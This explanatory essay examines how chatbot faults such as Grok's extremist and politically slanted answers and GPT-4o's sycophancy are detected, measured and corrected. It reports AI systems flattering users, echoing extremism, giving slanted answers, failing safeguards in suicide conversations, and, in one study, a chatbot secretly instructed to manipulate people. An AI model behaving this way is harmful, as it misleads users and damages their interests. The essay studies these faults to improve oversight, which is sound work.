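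In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that an update had accidentally restored some old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people. Another was to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so Grok repeated the extremism in those posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot. The company identified the responsible lines by testing variations of the instructions, and credited X's millions of users with helping it find the problem quickly.

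Reversing a change to a chatbot's instructions does not always restore its old behaviour. In February 2025, xAI briefly instructed Grok not to name Elon Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's answers stayed softer even after xAI removed the instruction. xAI may also have changed the model in other ways, but outsiders could not tell.

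A more gradual political slant took longer to document. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). A business version of Grok that ran without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, which is strong evidence that the prompts caused the slant.

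The newspaper could run this comparison partly because xAI had promised after the May incident to publish its system prompts. Even so, the results appeared only around the start of September, nearly two months after the July changes.

Whether the slant is corrected also depends on what the chatbot's owner regards as a mistake. According to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025), a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to "low fertility rates", in line with his own views. A company that can change an answer overnight can introduce a slant as quickly as it can correct one.

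Asking a chatbot about its own bias is not a reliable check. One user saw Grok 4 look up Musk's posts before saying whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, though in tests by the news agency AFP, Grok did not cite Musk for most questions. When asked, Grok denied having instructions to consult his opinions, according to SpaceDaily. The denial may have been true, because a model can pick up a habit in training without any instruction.

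### What the fast corrections leave out

The fast corrections of ChatGPT and Grok may be unrepresentative, because correction times can be measured only for quirks that someone has found. Suppose ten quirks arise in a year. Users notice two within days and the developer fixes each in a week, while the other eight remain undiscovered. Anyone who looks at the known cases will conclude that a quirk lasts a week.

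The known cases were also unusually easy to notice. They began suddenly, and a single answer was enough to show that something was wrong. Many users saw the same fault and could compare examples online. A slight political slant in private conversations may have none of these features. Each answer could be acceptable on its own, and the slant could have been there since the model's release, so users would have no earlier behaviour to compare it with.

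A mild quirk can also cause more total exposure than a severe one if it lasts long enough. Suppose the April version of GPT-4o produced 10 more units of flattery a day than a candid model would, and the March version produced 1 more. Four days of the April version would add 40 units, while roughly 100 days of the March version, from the end of April to early August, would add 100. The milder version may not have done more harm, because people may ignore mild flattery altogether. But a company that judges its success by how quickly it removes the worst version could miss most of the exposure.

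### How many people it takes to see a small effect

If no single answer reveals a quirk, researchers can find its effect by comparing large groups. They randomly assign one group the usual model and another a more candid or balanced one, then measure an outcome such as opinion on a policy. Because the assignment is random, a reliable difference between the groups shows that the model caused it.

Suppose that the true difference is *d* standard deviations and that each group has *n* people. The measured difference will vary by chance, with a typical error of √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect needs to be about 2.8 times this error:

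d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n ≈ 16/d²

If an effect is half as large, the researchers need four times as many people.

| Effect in standard deviations | People per group | Cost of both groups at $5 a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | $4,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | $64,000 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 | $1.6 million |

Opinions on a political scale from 0 to 100 might have a standard deviation of 25. A one-point shift would then be 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 10,000 people per group. Detecting a shift of a tenth of a point would take a million per group. The three British experiments on political persuasion had 76,977 participants in total, an exceptional number for academic research. With that many people split into two equal groups, a study could reliably detect an effect of about 0.02 standard deviations but not one of 0.01.

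Researchers can reduce these numbers by also asking people's opinions before the conversation. If the earlier and later answers correlate at 0.8, they need only 36% as many people, or 57,600 per group for an effect of 0.01. A trial of that size is still far beyond most university budgets, especially if it has to last for months.

ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, so 320,000 people are 0.04% of its audience. OpenAI would still have to find out what those people believe, which it can't tell from their clicks. If one person in 50 answered a survey, OpenAI would have to invite 16 million people, or 2% of its users, to get 320,000 responses. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't.

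Measuring an effect on rare crises would take an even larger trial. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, and a candid model would lower that rate by a tenth, OpenAI would need about 2.3 million people per group to detect the drop. It could run a trial that large too, and could count cases without a survey, though its detector would have to work equally well on both models' conversations.

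A large trial can still miss a harm if it measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial of the April update compared two versions on real users, but it measured approval, so it found that people liked the more flattering one. A trial can also miss effects that spread from person to person. If people using a slanted model influence friends who use a balanced one, both groups' opinions move and the difference between them shrinks.

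### Whether users protect themselves

Users who know that chatbots can be sycophantic may still fail to recognise and discount it while they are working. In the programming experiment by Bo and colleagues, most of the 24 students failed to distinguish the agreeable chatbot from the corrective one. But when the researchers later asked about chatbots in real life, 12 of the students described ones that gave inconsistent answers in order to keep agreeing with them.

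Some users deliberately test chatbots for sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users proposed ideas they knew were bad, pretended to be a different person, or put the same question to several chatbots. Comparing chatbots helps less when they share a bias. People's memories of older models can also be unreliable. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's account.

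Some users noticed the flattery and wanted it, particularly people who were isolated or dealing with trauma. This complicates any plan that relies on users to complain. The forum also attracts people with strong feelings about ChatGPT, so its posts can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary users would notice.

Suspicion makes chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans. ChatGPT argued against an economic belief that each participant held but most academic economists reject, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest warning included a picture of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with a politician from that party.

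Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less persuasion (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the belief completely dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. In the transcripts, warned participants wrote and argued more, so they had not simply stopped paying attention.

This defence only partly works, since nearly three quarters of the persuasion remained. It also blocked good information, because the chatbot was arguing for the view that most economists hold. And the warnings concerned bias towards the opposing party, whereas people who use a model that leans towards their own party have less reason to become suspicious.

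A more specific warning worked much better. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. About half of them saw a notice after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. The interface then labelled manipulative replies and let users see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. These people's beliefs moved 78% less in the chatbot's direction than the other participants' beliefs did.

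The result shows the effect good information could have, but no existing product could supply that information for an accidental quirk. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic before it wrote each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. A model that has merely learned to leave out one side's arguments has no such choice to display. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text of 100 replies, two of them agreed only moderately. A language model barely agreed with either of them, scoring 0.01 to 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The initial notice may also have caused much of the effect, which the study can't rule out because no group received the notice alone.

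### Whether a correction can reach people

Some effects disappear on their own. In the longest follow-up, political persuasion by AI had mostly faded after five to ten months, though an election may come before then. If false beliefs remain, the developer could have the chatbot correct itself. A user can still apologise to a friend months after a chatbot encouraged a quarrel, but a death or a lost pension may be impossible to reverse.

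Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether the source of a correction affects belief and trust. They had 120 people chat with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a common false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Participants later received a correction from Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally well, but people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.8 when the correction came from elsewhere.

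This weakens one commercial argument against corrections, since admitting a mistake damaged trust less than having another source expose it. But every participant received a correction, so the experiment doesn't show how much trust Drew would have kept if nobody had corrected the mistake. The correction also came within minutes and concerned one checkable fact. It would be much harder to tell millions of people that a chatbot had agreed with them too readily about their marriages for three months, and the company would first have to find out which conversations had gone wrong.

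People who felt closer to Drew changed their minds more when Drew corrected itself, but closeness made no such difference when the correction came from the other sources. Self-correction could therefore be useful for the most attached users, but the same attachment could also make the original error more persuasive.

### Safeguards and what they cost

Testing for sycophancy before each release is probably the easiest way to detect the quirk. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when user trials look good. In GPT-5's system card, its public account of the model's safety tests, OpenAI later reported that early measurements on real traffic showed 69% less sycophancy than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less for paying users. These are the company's own figures, and several things changed between the two models,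 so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the tests.

Reducing sycophancy can have side effects, like the coldness that appeared in seven of the eight models told to put accuracy first. A developer that trains against one test may also teach its model to flatter in ways the test doesn't detect.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an ordinary model with more objective and more sycophantic versions. The ordinary model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, and the objective one 54.8%. When a user pushed back on factual questions, the ordinary model was right 59.6% of the time, the objective one 81.9%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Changing a model's behaviour can therefore make it much more accurate under pressure. However, the quality of the final texts people wrote with these versions did not differ significantly, so a better test score does not necessarily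 mean a better result for the user.

Staged release limits how many people encounter a quirk before someone finds it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so releasing the flattering update to 1% of them would have reached about 5 million people. Staging also delays the full release, which matters to a company with fast-moving rivals. OpenAI also proposed an opt-in early testing phase. Volunteers may well spot obvious faults, but enthusiasts are a poor sample of vulnerable users, and a short trial can't reveal an effect that takes months to appear.

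Long trials with a comparison group would address that gap and could also show whether the model is causing the harm. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but lonely people may also have chosen to use it more. With two equal groups, a study of this size could reliably detect effects of about 0.18 standard deviations, but would miss most smaller ones.

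The choice of comparison matters as much as the size. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a chatbot that supports the user's views with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. Two of its studies add a chatbot that challenges the user, which lets the researchers separate the effect of support from the effect of criticism. They also checked that participants perceived the chatbots as intended.

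Outside audits address the risk that a company finds a quirk and keeps quiet about it. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025), by three former US consumer-protection officials, lists questions that companies have left open. They include whether a company has tested how sycophancy affects growth and subscriptions, which outsiders can examine a model before release, how quickly the company responds to harmful answers, and how it has informed the people who received them. Publishing this information would cost far less than running a trial. Giving auditors real conversations would reveal more but put users' privacy at risk.

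In the Grok case, published system prompts helped journalists trace the slant, but they would not have revealed a slant that came from training. Even if an audit finds a slant, that won't by itself make the owner want to correct it.

### Lawsuits and official demands

Lawsuits can give a company a reason to act when its users don't. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself, and his parents filed one of the suits in August. OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. In October it released an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company had begun some of this work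 before the Raines sued, so it is hard to say how much their suit contributed.

Courts are best suited to harms with an identifiable victim and a transcript of the conversation. A voter whose opinion moved by half a point would struggle to prove an injury and could not show which conversation caused it. The laws on catastrophic and systemic risk also mostly leave such cases to the companies' judgment.

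American officials have acted more directly on political slant. In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a Reuters report from that December that the government would require companies to measure political bias in the AI they sell to federal agencies. This gives vendors a financial reason to look for slant. The requirement covers only government purchases, but a company that uses the same model in its public chatbot might change it for everyone.

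### When a neutrality rule creates a common slant

The main objection to such rules is that somebody has to decide what counts as neutral. Suppose four equally popular chatbots lean by −2, −1, +1 and +2 points on some political scale, so their average lean is zero. A government then requires all of them to meet its own standard of neutrality, which is off by +0.5. Each chatbot now leans less, but the average has moved from zero to +0.5, and a user who compares all four will find that they agree.

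The objection is weaker if the chatbots already lean the same way. If they start at −2, −2, −1 and −1, their average is −1.5, and the same rule reduces the size of the common slant to 0.5. This may be closer to the present situation, since people in the American survey saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all models, although tests that use other standards differ on its size.

The rule would still create a single point of control. A later government could redefine neutrality and shift every chatbot's answers at once, including those about the government's own record. An official certificate might also make users less wary. In the experiment with ChatGPT, suspicion of bias reduced persuasion by 28%, so users who trusted the certificate might accept more of whatever slant remained.

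Governments could reduce this danger by requiring developers to publish how their models perform on several independent tests, without setting a score that every model must reach. Journalists and rival parties could then dispute the results, and companies could still take different approaches. Whoever chose the tests would keep some influence over what counts as the middle, but could not move every model there.
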